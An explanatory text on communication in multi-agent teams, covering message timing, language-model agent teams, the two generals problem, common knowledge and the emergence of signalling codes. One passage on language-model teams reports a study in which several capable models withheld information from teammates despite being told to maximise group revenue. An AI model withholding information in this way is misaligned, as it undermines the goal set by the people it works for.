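Speaking only on contradiction avoided most of the communication in every task, but it lost anywhere from none of the reward on the small football field to half of it in pushing boxes. Sharing the radio channel needed no messages because one agent almost always had something to transmit and the other rarely did, so the busier agent could go first. In shorter runs of pushing boxes, Roth's method earned more, for example 85.2 against 67.5 over ten steps, but its agents communicated in 68% of the steps instead of about 11%. Wu and colleagues applied no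 penalty for messages in these tests, so the figures do not show which method would be better under a given penalty.

An observation can also be useful without being surprising. The scout sees the load in the north half the time, so seeing it there never contradicts anything, and under this rule the scout would never tell the carrier. The rule would never lead to a message in the tiger problem either, although one report can be worth 11.5. Whatever an agent hears, there is a chance of at least 0.85 × 0.15, or about 13%, that it would hear this while its partner heard the opposite side.

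### The trouble with looking one step ahead

Roth calls the value of a message *myopic* because the agent judges it from the present step. This can make an agent speak too early, too late or not at all.

Suppose the carrier must walk one step to reach the fork between the two sites, and the load moves to the other site during that step with probability 0.2. A message costs 0.25. If the scout compares only speaking now with never speaking, it speaks now, because that earns 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55 and silence earns 0.5. But if it waits and speaks when the carrier reaches the fork, the pair earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

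The opposite mistake happens when the channel is about to close. Suppose the load stays put but the carrier will be out of range by the time it reaches the fork. The carrier starts on the same road whichever site is right, so the scout's information would not change the team's next action. If the scout speaks only when its message would change that action, it stays silent, and the carrier has to guess which road to take at the fork.

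Valuing messages one at a time can also miss their combined value. In Chu and Shen's example, one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. Suppose a third agent has to judge whether the two match. With no message or only one, it is right half the time, and with both it is always right. If each message costs 0.1, sending both gains 0.3 after costs, but neither is worth sending alone.

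Planning only one step ahead can also affect how agents act. In Wu and colleagues' box-pushing task, agents could push small boxes alone or a large box together for a much higher reward. Their silent team earned −16 over 100 steps, which they attribute to planning only one step ahead in a task with several goals. Al-Husseini and colleagues calculated the best possible policies for another version of the task over five steps. A silent team could earn 107.7, and a team that shared everything could earn 109.1. The tasks differ in length and detail, but the comparison suggests that much of the loss for Wu and colleagues' silent team came from poor planning, and that the value of communication was smaller than the gap in the table.

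### Teams that can talk only at certain moments

In Al-Husseini and colleagues' own model, where actions can affect later chances to talk, a random waiting time determines when each agent can next share information. When the time runs out, the agent adds its actions and observations to a shared record and can read what others have added. Until then, it acts on what it already knows. The team shares everything if the waiting time is always zero, and is an ordinary silent team if it never runs out. The model also includes penalties for sending messages and fixed delays as special cases. Finding the best policy is NEXP-complete, as it is for a silent team.

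Al-Husseini and colleagues developed an exact planning algorithm and compared the best results with no sharing, sharing at certain moments, and constant sharing.

| Task | Steps | Never share | Share at certain moments | Always share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger problem | 8 | 12.2 | 27.2 | 47.7 |
| Firefighting | 5 | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| Mars rovers, sharing at the survey site | 5 | 13.27 | 13.27 | 14.39 |
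| Mars rovers, sharing at the drilling site | 5 | 13.27 | 14.39 | 14.39 |
| Medical evacuation by air and sea | 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |

In the tiger problem, the limited channel gave the team about two fifths of the gain from full sharing. In the evacuation, aircraft and boats with intermittent contact achieved 96% of what they achieved with constant contact. For the rovers, sharing only at the drilling site worked as well as constant sharing, while sharing only at the survey site worked no better than silence. When a team has few opportunities to talk, when and where it talks can matter more than how much.

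The algorithm handles only short tasks, and it ran out of memory on the evacuation at eight steps.

### Teams of language models

People who build systems from language models face a broader version of the same decision, because they can often avoid messages altogether by giving the whole task to one agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their answers. In the others, they reported to a coordinator, debated with one another, or did both. The researchers kept the instructions, tools and total computing budget the same, and tested nine models on six sets of tasks, for 260 combinations in all.

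| Tasks | One agent's success rate | Best team's success rate | Relative change, worst to best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | −35% to +9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −70% to −39% |

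In financial analysis, agents could read regulatory news, company filings and operational reports in parallel, and a coordinator combined what they found. In Minecraft, one agent could look up a recipe, move the material and craft the item in three turns. Teams split this work into researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting. But every agent could see the inventory, and looking up a recipe took one step, so the agents had almost nothing useful to tell one another.

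Agents that communicated also took more turns. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns, compared with 26.1 for agents that debated, 27.7 for agents with a coordinator, and 44.3 for agents that had a coordinator and also debated. Because the total token budget was fixed, every token used for messages left fewer for the task.

Kim and colleagues suggest that a team is unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This rule correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task type in software and command-line work. The exact figure is less certain than this record suggests, because it is the ratio of two statistical estimates, and one of them, the effect of the number of agents, was indistinguishable from zero. Office work is an exception to the rule, since a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time but debating agents did slightly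 better. Teams also don't always help when a single agent succeeds less than 45% of the time, as command-line work shows. In a later version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the researchers call the threshold a practical selection rule and not a universal principle. The strongest models they tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the rule holds, better models will pass the threshold on more tasks, and teams will help on fewer.

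Similar problems appear in software projects. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), two models working together did worse than one alone. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured the tokens that teams of different sizes used to build web applications. Token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents, but the team's total kept rising as more agents joined.

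Even when messages are free, agents may fail to send them. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, eight models were told to maximise the group's revenue and could share information at no cost. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it, and small rewards for sharing helped these models. For models that were willing but less competent, an explicit communication protocol roughly doubled performance.

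In *What Should Agents Say?*, Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested a protocol that restricts each message to three fields. The *action* is what the agent has done or what the next agent should do, the *state* is the evidence behind it, and the *result* is the output that others need. Agents can still reason at length in private, but that reasoning does not enter the shared history.

The researchers tested the protocol on questions whose evidence they had split between two agents, and on a sequence of four agents that planned, criticised, revised and solved a problem. The table gives results for the largest model they used, Qwen3-32B. The score for the split questions measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer.

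| What agents pass on | Split questions, score | Split questions, tokens | Four-agent sequence, accuracy | Four-agent sequence, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, with the full history | 50.1 | 8,857 | 68.0% | 32,762 |
| Free text, with only the latest message | 54.2 | 5,871 | 71.8% | 21,939 |
| Answers in a debate among four agents | 60.3 | 12,258 | 73.6% | 99,676 |
| Action, state and result | 61.5 | 4,821 | 73.7% | 19,083 |

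The protocol matched the debate's accuracy with far fewer tokens, and it was more accurate than free text while also using fewer tokens. Shorter messages did not always reduce total token use, however. When the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, sent only the result on the split questions, its score fell from 69.9 to 64.3 and total token use rose by 12.9%. Leaving out just the action or just the state lowered the score by about five points. Huang and colleagues suggest that a result without its context is ambiguous to the receiver, which makes the exchange less efficient.

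They also applied the protocol to two coding tools, using Qwen3-14B to fix real software issues. SWE-agent runs a single agent, so the agent's messages go to itself at a later turn. With the protocol, it read about half as many tokens (156.0 million instead of 314.6 million) and fixed 121 of 500 issues instead of 128. OpenHands fixed 115 issues instead of 97 and used about 10% fewer tokens per fixed issue. The changes in the number of fixed issues are small enough to be due to chance, but the drop in tokens read by SWE-agent is too large for that.

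## When no number of messages is enough

Pynadath and Tambe's proof that free messages let a team plan like a single agent assumes that every message arrives. If the channel sometimes loses messages, a team may need to communicate and still be unable to guarantee that its members act together, however many messages they send.

### Two generals and a messenger

The computer scientist Jim Gray introduced the *coordinated attack problem* in 1978. Two divisions of an army sit on hilltops above an enemy-held valley. They will win if they attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals, A and B, have not agreed on a plan, and neither will attack unless sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost in the dark or run into the enemy.

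Suppose A's message "attack at dawn" gets through. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows it, and B realises that A won't attack without knowing this. B therefore sends back a confirmation. When it arrives, A knows that B has the plan, but B can't tell whether the confirmation arrived, so A has to confirm that it did. In Halpern and Moses's version of the story, in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), the messenger gets through every time that night, but the generals still never reach a point where both can safely attack.

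Yemini and Cohen proved the general result a year after Gray posed the problem, according to *Common knowledge revisited*. To see why it holds, suppose some procedure guarantees that neither general ever attacks alone, and that on some nights it leads both to attack. Among those nights, take one with the fewest delivered messages. At least one message arrived, since otherwise B would not have heard of the plan. The general who sent the last delivered message received nothing after it, so he would still have attacked if it had been lost. The other would have attacked too, because the procedure never lets one general attack alone. Both would then have attacked with one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the choice of night. Therefore, under any procedure that guarantees neither general attacks alone, the generals never attack.

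### Common knowledge

Each message that arrives adds a level to what the generals know about each other's knowledge. After the first, B knows the plan. After the second, A knows that B knows it, and after the third, B knows that A knows that B knows it. Common knowledge requires every such level.

For some tasks a few levels of knowledge are enough. Halpern and Moses use a puzzle in which a father tells his children that at least one of them has mud on their forehead, then asks repeatedly whether any of them can prove that they are muddy. The children see each other's foreheads but not their own, and they answer at the same moment. Suppose only Alice and Bob are muddy. Each already knew that somebody was, but Alice didn't know that Bob knew, because if her own forehead was clean, Bob could see no mud at all. The father's public statement adds this second level, so Alice now knows that Bob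 knows. When Bob doesn't answer "yes" to the first question, Alice concludes that he sees mud on her. Bob reasons in the same way, and both answer "yes" to the second question. With k muddy children, solving the puzzle takes k levels of knowledge and no more.

No finite number of levels of knowledge is enough for the attack. Halpern and Moses prove that if a procedure never lets one general attack alone, then whenever the generals attack, they have common knowledge that they are attacking. A general who attacks knows that both are attacking. Since this is true every time they attack, each general also knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one level. Halpern and Moses also prove that if any message may fail to arrive, delivering messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them.

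The generals could still coordinate using facts that become common knowledge without messages. If both have perfectly synchronised clocks, then at five o'clock it is common knowledge that it is five o'clock, so generals who agreed before parting to attack at five can do so together.

Uncertainty about timing can prevent common knowledge even when every message arrives. Suppose a message from one robot, R2, reaches another, D2, either at once or after exactly d seconds, and the robots share no clock. R2 has to wait d seconds to be sure that D2 has the message. D2 can't tell whether the message was delayed, so it has to wait d seconds after receiving it to be sure that R2 is sure. Because the message may have taken d seconds to arrive, R2 can't be sure that D2 has finished waiting until 2d seconds after sending it. Each further level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another d seconds, so the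 message never becomes common knowledge. If the delay were always exactly d, or if the robots shared a clock and R2 wrote the time on the message, the message would become common knowledge d seconds after R2 sent it.

No real system keeps perfect time, so Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, neither computers nor people ever gain common knowledge of anything new. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, regard this as a fault in the definition and propose another, in which each agent can have the relevant knowledge at a different time. When the sender sends a message, it knows that the receiver will know, on receiving it, that the sender knew, and so on. By this definition, a note that a carrier pigeon takes seven or eight hours to deliver is common knowledge, as long as pigeons always arrive. The new definition does not help the two generals, because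 their messenger might not arrive.

### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that a long run of confirmations can be no better than silence, though one might expect it to be almost as good as common knowledge. Two players each choose between a safe action and a risky one, which succeeds only if conditions are right and both players take it. Only one player learns what the conditions are. If they are right for the risky action, the players' computers automatically send messages back and forth, each confirming the last, until one fails to arrive. An *equilibrium* is a joint policy in which neither player would gain by changing only their own part. Rubinstein proved that there is only one equilibrium in which the informed player takes the safe action when that is the right one, and that in this equilibrium both players always take the safe action,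 however many messages have arrived.

Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, turn the game back into a story about generals. Only general A knows whether the enemy is prepared, and if it is, any attack fails. A general who stays put earns 0, one who joins a successful attack earns 1, and one who joins a failed attack loses more, say 10. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the enemy is prepared and a 1% chance that any given message is lost. Each general decides for himself whether to attack.

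1. A never attacks a prepared enemy.
2. Suppose B has received nothing. Either the enemy is prepared (probability 0.02), or it is unprepared and A's message went astray (0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098). The enemy is therefore prepared with probability 0.02/0.0298, or about 67%. Even if A is sure to attack an unprepared enemy, B would lose 6.4 on average by attacking, so B stays put.
3. Suppose A has sent the message but received no confirmation. Either the message went astray (0.01), or it arrived and the confirmation went astray (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The chance that B has heard nothing, and will stay put, is 50.25%. A would lose at least 4.5 on average by attacking, so A stays put.
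4. Suppose B has received A's message and confirmed it, but has heard nothing since. There is again a 50.25% chance that the confirmation went astray, in which case A stays put. So B stays put too.

The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. The exchange stops only when a message fails to arrive, and the general left waiting can't tell whether the lost message was his own or the reply to it. His doubt is as great after a hundred messages as after one. The generals never attack, even though the enemy is unprepared 98% of the time and 99% of messages arrive.

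In *Faulty Communication* (2000), Morris argues that the result also holds with more realistic timing of messages, and with more than two players who meet in public but never all together.

### High confidence instead of certainty

People and computers routinely coordinate over channels that lose messages, partly because they seldom need a guarantee. Morris and Shin first treat the generals as a team that shares one reward and follows whatever rule it has agreed on. The table applies their formulas to the same figures, counting 1 for a successful attack and −10 for a failed one.

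| Rule | Average reward |
|---|---|
| A attacks if the enemy is unprepared, B always attacks | 0.78 |
| A attacks if the enemy is unprepared, B attacks if a message arrives | 0.872 |
| As above, but A also waits for a confirmation | 0.863 |
| Attack whenever the enemy is unprepared, with a perfect channel | 0.98 |

Waiting for a confirmation makes the result slightly worse. It hardly changes the chance that one general attacks alone, because the confirmation can get lost as easily as the first message. It also means that neither general attacks on nights when the first message is lost.

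Generals who decide for themselves can coordinate too if they drop the confirmations. Suppose A sends a single message and B never replies. A is then 99% sure that B will attack, so attacking earns him 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89 on average, and both attack whenever the message arrives. With the chain of confirmations, not hearing back gave A a reason to doubt. In *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, Binmore and Samuelson (2001) let the players choose whether to send messages, where sending one lowers their payoff. In one equilibrium a single message is sent and the players coordinate whenever it arrives, but in another they ignore messages. According to *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator who informs both players in the same way can also make the risky action possible if messages rarely fail.

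Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, explain what separates these cases. A fact is *common p-belief* if each agent gives it a probability of at least p, gives a probability of at least p to the others doing the same, and so on without end. Instead of checking every level, it is enough to find an event that implies the fact and that everyone believes with probability at least p whenever it happens. With a single message, "the message arrived" is such an event for p = 0.99, since B is then certain of it and A is 99% sure. That is enough for a general who stands to win 1 or lose 10, because he will attack if he is more than 10/11 (about 91%) sure the other will attack. Morris and Shin show that with the chain of confirmations, the enemy's unpreparedness is never common p-belief for any p of one half or more, even when the generals have reached many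 levels of knowledge.

Oyama (2015), in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, sets out the general result for games with finitely many actions. In some equilibria, each player would lose by deviating when everyone knows the payoffs for certain. Players can still follow such an equilibrium almost all the time without that certainty if the payoffs are almost always common p-belief, with p close enough to 1.

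Coordination is easier still when the generals have the same payoffs. In the electronic mail game, each general would rather the other attacked alone than do so himself. If both instead lost 10 when either attacked alone, A would worry, while waiting for a confirmation, about leaving B to attack without him. He would lose 4.98 on average by holding back and 4.53 by attacking, so he would attack, and the pair could succeed even with the chain of confirmations. Morris and Shin prove more generally that generals with the same payoffs can attack together with high probability under any arrangement of messages, if the enemy is very likely to be unprepared.

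Some kinds of coordination need more than high confidence. Morris and Shin also imagine the generals in peacetime, meeting on a long street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. Each wants to be close to the other, and prefers the other to be near the bar in dry weather and near the restaurant in wet weather. One sees the weather and the other has a forecast that is right 99% of the time. Each general's best spot is an average of the places where the other might be, with weights of 0.99 and 0.01. The distance between one general's dry-weather and wet-weather spots is therefore 0.98 times the distance between the other's. Since this holds in both directions, each distance equals 0.98² times itself, so it must be zero. The generals therefore meet in the same place whatever the weather. If they could choose only between the two ends of the street, the forecast would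 be accurate enough for them to go to the right one.

### Goals that a team can reach

Designers can make failure rare by repeating messages. Suppose A knows that the enemy is unprepared and each messenger independently has a 10% chance of failing. If B attacks whenever at least one messenger arrives, the team's results are as follows.

| Messengers | Chance that none arrives | Average reward if A attacks |
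|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.989 |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 0.99999 |

With one messenger A should stay put, and with two he should attack. No number of messengers brings the chance of failure to zero, and if sending each one lowers the payoff by 0.02, the fourth isn't worth sending. The messengers must also fail independently, because sending more doesn't help if one storm can stop them all.

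Engineers can also require less than simultaneous action. Halpern and Moses worked out what a team can guarantee on different channels, provided the team does not act when no messages get through.

| Channel | Acting at the same instant | Acting within a fixed time of each other | All acting eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages may be lost | No | No | No |
| Messages always arrive, but with no limit on the delay | No | No | Yes |
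| Messages always arrive within a known time | Only with a shared clock | Yes | Yes |

On a channel that loses messages, no procedure can guarantee even that if one general attacks, the other will eventually attack. When the chance of loss is low, a procedure can make it very probable that if one attacks, the other will too. Where messages always arrive in time, a short delay between the agents' actions is often harmless. Halpern and Moses give the example of a database with copies at several sites, which record a new transaction at slightly different times. The copies may disagree briefly, but they agree once every site has recorded it.

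A deadline can remove even that gap. In an example from Gonczarowski and Moses, two generals plan to attack at sundown, and each needs an hour to prepare. Around noon, the first general learns whether conditions will be right and sends the second an emissary who is certain to arrive within two hours. If conditions are right, the first general starts preparing when he sends the emissary, and the second starts when the emissary arrives. Both attack at sundown, although neither knows exactly when the other began preparing.

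When messages may be lost, it matters a great deal what the agents do by default. Suppose A and B agree beforehand to attack at dawn unless A cancels. With the earlier figures, the enemy is unprepared 98% of the time, and both attack without a message. In the remaining 2%, A sends a cancellation, but 1% of cancellations are lost and B attacks alone. The average reward is 0.98 − 0.02 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.978, compared with 0.872 when B waits for an order to attack. B attacks alone about once in 5,000 nights under this plan, whereas A attacks alone about once in 100 nights when B waits for an order. Waiting for an order would be the better default only if the enemy was prepared more than about 52% of the time.

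## How a signalling code can arise from a coordination problem

In the two generals problem, messages can be lost, but both generals already understand what "attack at dawn" means. Agents without a common language can't agree on a code, because they would need a common language to do so. Any code they come to share has to develop through their attempts to coordinate.

### Lewis's signalling game

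If the scout gets a lamp that can show red or blue, and neither colour means anything yet, the scout and carrier game becomes the signalling game that David Lewis introduced in 1969. The scout has four possible rules for choosing a colour, and the carrier has four for choosing a site. The table shows the average reward for each of the 16 pairs of rules.

| Scout's rule | Carrier: north on red, south on blue | Carrier: south on red, north on blue | Carrier: always north | Carrier: always south |
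|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red for north, blue for south | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Blue for north, red for south | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always red | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always blue | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two pairs of strategies earn 1, two earn 0 and twelve earn one half. The two that earn 1 are the codes, which Lewis called signalling systems. If one agent abandons a code while the other keeps using it, the reward falls. Both codes earn the same reward, so which one the agents use depends only on their history.

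The pair can also get stuck without a code. If the scout always shows red and the carrier always goes north, neither can do better by changing alone, because the carrier ignores the lamp and would learn nothing by watching it. This is an example of *pooling*, using the same signal for different situations so that the receiver can't tell them apart.

### Learning from success alone

Very simple learners can find a code. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, in *Learning to signal* (2009), studied agents that choose by drawing balls from urns. The scout has one urn for each site, each starting with a red ball and a blue ball. The carrier has one urn for each colour, each starting with a "north" ball and a "south" ball. When the load is north, the scout draws a ball at random from its north urn and shows that colour. The carrier then draws a ball at random from its urn for that colour and walks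 to the site on the ball. Each agent puts its ball back and, only if the carrier found the load, adds another of the same kind to that urn.

Here is how the first four rounds might go. The last column gives the chance that the next round will succeed, calculated before anyone knows where the next load is.

| Round | Scout's north urn | Scout's south urn | Carrier's red urn | Carrier's blue urn | Chance of success next |
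|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 red, 1 blue | 1 red, 1 blue | 1 north, 1 south | 1 north, 1 south | 50% |
| 1. Load north, scout shows red, carrier goes north | 2 red, 1 blue | 1 red, 1 blue | 2 north, 1 south | 1 north, 1 south | 51.4% |
| 2. Load south, scout shows blue, carrier goes south | 2 red, 1 blue | 1 red, 2 blue | 2 north, 1 south | 1 north, 2 south | 55.6% |
| 3. Load north, scout shows blue, carrier goes south | no change | no change | no change | no change | 55.6% |
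| 4. Load north, scout shows red, carrier goes north | 3 red, 1 blue | 1 red, 2 blue | 3 north, 1 south | 1 north, 2 south | 58.7% |

The success in round 1 affects what blue is likely to mean, although nobody has used blue yet. Red now leads the carrier south one time in three, while blue still does so half the time. So if the pair succeeds with a load in the south in round 2, there is a three in five chance that the scout showed blue. If they succeed with red instead, their chance of success returns to 50%.

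Both agents add balls in the same rounds, so the scout's urns are enough to calculate the chance of success. If the north urn holds a red and b blue balls, and the south urn holds c red and d blue, the chance is

½ + (ad − bc)² / (2(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

It can never fall below one half. The quantity ad − bc is positive when red goes with north more than with south, and negative when red goes more with south. When the counts are taken as proportions, further learning tends to push this quantity further from zero. At exactly zero there is no push, but chance draws soon move it to one side. Argiento and colleagues proved that these chance movements, which shrink as the urns fill, are still large enough to prevent the pair from settling at zero. With probability 1, the share of successful rounds approaches 100%, and each of the two codes emerges with probability one half. Starting with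 different numbers of balls changes the odds between the codes, but one of them still emerges.

The theorem sets no limit on how long a pair takes to converge on a code. In the simulations in Barrett's *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* (2006), pairs typically had a success rate above 99.9% after a million rounds. Three of the 1,000 runs were still below 80%, though they too eventually approached a code. Agents that can do more than draw balls could be much faster. Argiento and colleagues point out that the sender could pick a code and stick to it while the receiver adapts, but the two would need to know beforehand which of them should stay fixed.

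Urn learners need to observe only their own rewards and may not even know that they are playing with somebody else, according to Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues in *Some dynamics of signaling games* (2014).

In simulations, Argiento and colleagues found that agents using urn learning also always learned to signal in two kinds of larger team. In the first, there are four possible situations and two senders, and each sender can tell only which half of the four the situation falls in, like one scout who can tell north from south and another who can tell east from west. In the second, the sender reaches the receiver only through an intermediary, who has to learn both to read the sender's signals and to produce its own.

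### Partial pooling

Natural selection can produce a code in much the same way as learning does. In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, a chapter of his book *Signals*, Skyrms considers populations in which a rule spreads if it earns more than the average. With two equally likely situations and two signals, almost every starting mixture of rules evolves into a code. Skyrms had called the emergence of meaning "a moral certainty" in 1996, but he retracts that claim here because it fails when there are more situations or when they are not equally likely.

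With three sites and three colours, a pair can settle into *partial pooling*, which conveys some information but less than a full code would. In one of Barrett's runs, when the load was at the first site, the scout showed red 56% of the time and green 44%. When the load was at either of the other two sites, the scout showed blue. (The colours stand for his numbered signals.) The carrier went to the first site on red or green. On blue, it went to the second site 62% of the time and to the third 38%. The pair always succeeded with loads at the first site and about half the time with the rest, for an overall success rate of two thirds, compared with one third for guessing.

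The pair would do better if green meant the third site, but neither agent can make that change alone. If only the scout changes, the carrier still goes to the first site when it sees green. If only the carrier changes, it misses many of the loads at the first site. The pair now does exactly as well as a pair that has only two colours. If the scout had stopped using green altogether, the colour would have been free for a new use. Huttegger and colleagues point out that partial pooling leaves no signal unused, so newcomers with a full code can't spread through a population by exploiting a spare one.

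Barrett found that such failures became more common as the number of situations grew.

| Sites and colours | Runs that failed to reach a full code | Success rate in the failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.6% | about 67% |
| 4 | 21.9% | about 75% |
| 8 | 59.4% | mostly between 75% and 87.5% |

Giving the agents more time hardly helps. With four sites, 23.2% of runs had failed after 100,000 rounds, and 19 out of 100 had failed after 100 million. Simulations can't rule out extremely slow progress, and Argiento and colleagues had left open whether partial pooling could last for ever. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) proved that it can. The proof covers any number of equally likely situations and any number of signals, and links each situation to the signals that stay in use for it. A pattern of links has a positive probability of being the final outcome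 if every situation and signal has a link and every connected group of links contains only one situation or only one signal. In Barrett's example, red and green form one group with the first site, and blue forms another with the remaining two.

Spare signals reduce the risk of failure, because a site that would otherwise have to share a colour may get its own. In 200 runs of each case, Barrett found that 12% of pairs with three sites and three colours failed, compared with 1.5% with four colours and none with five. The resulting codes had redundant signals.

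Agents can also learn from failure by removing a ball of the kind they drew, as long as at least one of each kind remains. With four sites, adding one ball after a success and removing one after a failure raised the share of runs that reached a code from 78.1% to 99.2%. Removing two after each failure lowered it to 76.0%, because the agents unlearned good habits. With eight sites, adding one and removing one was too harsh, and only 18.5% of runs reached a code. Adding two and removing one raised the share to 88.8%.

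A little random variation has a similar effect in evolving populations. Skyrms reports simulations by Kevin Zollman in which 4.7% of populations with three situations ended in partial pooling. When 1% or 0.1% of offspring adopted a random rule, the populations always reached something close to a full code.

### When one situation is much more likely

Pooling is also a risk with only two sites if one is much more likely to hold the load. If the load is north with probability p, a carrier that always goes north already earns p on average. A code can add at most 1 − p, so when p is high, the first steps towards a code bring little reward.

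Skyrms works through a case where the situation that calls for going north occurs 90% of the time. Suppose all the carriers go north whatever they see, while half the scouts always show red and the other half always show blue. Everyone earns 0.9. A new carrier that goes north on red and south on blue earns only 0.5 with these scouts, because it goes south half the time regardless of the situation. If the two situations were equally likely, everyone would earn 0.5, so the newcomer would lose nothing by reading the lamp and would gain when it met a scout whose colours fitted its rule.

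Random variation can again help, within limits. Skyrms reports a calculation by Josef Hofbauer and Simon Huttegger for scouts and carriers that mutate at the same low rate. A code always evolves if the more likely situation has a probability below about 0.78. Above about 0.79, the population may develop a code or stay stuck without one. If carriers mutate twice as often as scouts, the stuck state is unstable no matter how probable each situation is.

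A signalling code also arises more easily if agents with the same rule tend to meet each other. Suppose an agent whose rule is held by a share x of the population meets another agent with that rule with probability x + e(1 − x), where e runs from 0 for random meetings to 1 for perfect sorting. When one situation has a probability of 0.8, Skyrms finds that pooling becomes unstable at an e of about 0.45. If the odds are more lopsided, it takes a higher e to make pooling unstable.

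A code can be valuable even when one state is rare, if acting correctly in that state matters enough. Skyrms gives the example of a predator, which may come rarely but is dangerous to ignore. In the scout and carrier game, suppose the load is south only one time in ten but is then worth 9 instead of 1. Always going north earns 0.9 on average, always going south also earns 0.9, and a code earns 1.8. The code doubles the reward, just as it does when the two sites are equally likely and equally valuable.

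Barrett's simulations with three sites show how quickly unequal odds reduce the chance of a full code. Each row covers 100 runs.

| Probabilities of the three sites | Runs that reached a full code |
|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 92% |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 69% |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 42% |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 12% |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0% |

In the last row, 37 pairs succeeded 80% of the time, which the carrier could have matched by always going to the likeliest site. The other 63 succeeded 90% of the time. Skyrms notes that failures are most common when they lower the success rate least.

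People seem to have trouble in the same cases. *David Lewis in the Lab* (2015) describes experiments in which small groups played signalling games. The groups quickly settled on what the signals meant in Lewis's simplest game, but were less likely to do so when there were more than two situations or when some situations were more probable than others.

### Getting started

Urn learners have a head start because the scout always shows a colour and the carrier always chooses from the urn for that colour. The scout is signalling and the carrier is paying attention before either knows what the signals mean.

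Agents without that head start face a problem, because neither a signal nor a response is useful without the other. Scott-Phillips, Blythe and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *How do communication systems emerge?* (2012). Suppose that using the lamp reduces the pair's reward by c and watching it reduces the reward by w. The table shows the pair's average reward.

| | Carrier ignores the lamp | Carrier watches and follows a code |
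|---|---|---|
| Scout leaves the lamp dark | ½ | ½ − w |
| Scout uses the code | ½ − c | 1 − c − w |

If the two costs add up to less than one half, the pair would do better with the code than in silence. But starting from silence, an agent that changes alone makes things worse. If the costs are zero, a lone change does no harm but brings no benefit, so nothing encourages it to spread. This is why communication never appeared in the 500 simulations that Blythe and Scott-Phillips started from complete inaction.

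One way a code can start is for a cue to become a signal, which biologists call *ritualisation*. The scout might turn to face the load just to see it. A carrier that learns to go where the scout is facing benefits at once, because the way the scout faces already shows where the load is. The scout then has a reason to turn more clearly, or to turn when it otherwise would not. Territorial marking with urine probably arose this way, as did the signals of simulated foragers whose receivers learned from when a signal began. Bernard and colleagues note that other researchers have proposed the same origin for the honeybee's waggle dance.

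In the alternative, *sensory manipulation*, the response comes first. A carrier might already walk towards any light because it can see better there. A scout can use this habit by shining its lamp at the right site. Blythe and Scott-Phillips give the example of insects whose males offer food to females. In many of these species, females already gave priority to large prey, so a male carrying food had an opportunity to mate.

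Blythe and Scott-Phillips simulated both routes. Some populations started with agents that lit up when they found food but did not move, and others with agents that moved towards lights but never lit up. Communication emerged more often in the populations that started with agents that lit up.

They found two reasons. First, moving around helps an agent find food even when nobody is signalling, so selection favours movement from the start, and agents that move can then come to follow the lights. Turning on a light has no such benefit by itself. When the researchers cancelled the advantage that agents gained from movement alone, the two routes worked about equally well. Second, lights could also come on in places without food, which made them less reliable and reduced the chances of communication in populations that started with the response, even though the agents had nothing to gain by misleading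 one another. The researchers suggest that these differences help to explain why biologists report more cases of ritualisation.

People can also create signals by showing that they are trying to communicate. Blythe and Scott-Phillips compare their simulation with experiments in which human players had to coordinate through movements that had no agreed meaning and were not even agreed to be signals. Some pairs created a system from nothing. If a scout waves a lamp in an odd pattern, the pattern may not tell the carrier where the load is, but a human carrier would probably realise that the scout meant something by it and try to work out what. Blythe and Scott-Phillips argue that this depends on reasoning about other people's intentions and beliefs, which probably only humans can do well enough.

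### Names in a population

A code shared by two agents is of limited use in a group, where each agent meets many others. The *naming game* models how a whole population can come to use the same word without a leader. In a version that Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues published in 2006, agents meet two at a time. The speaker names an object with a word it knows, or makes one up if it knows none. If the listener also knows the word, both forget all their other words for the object. Otherwise, the listener learns the word.

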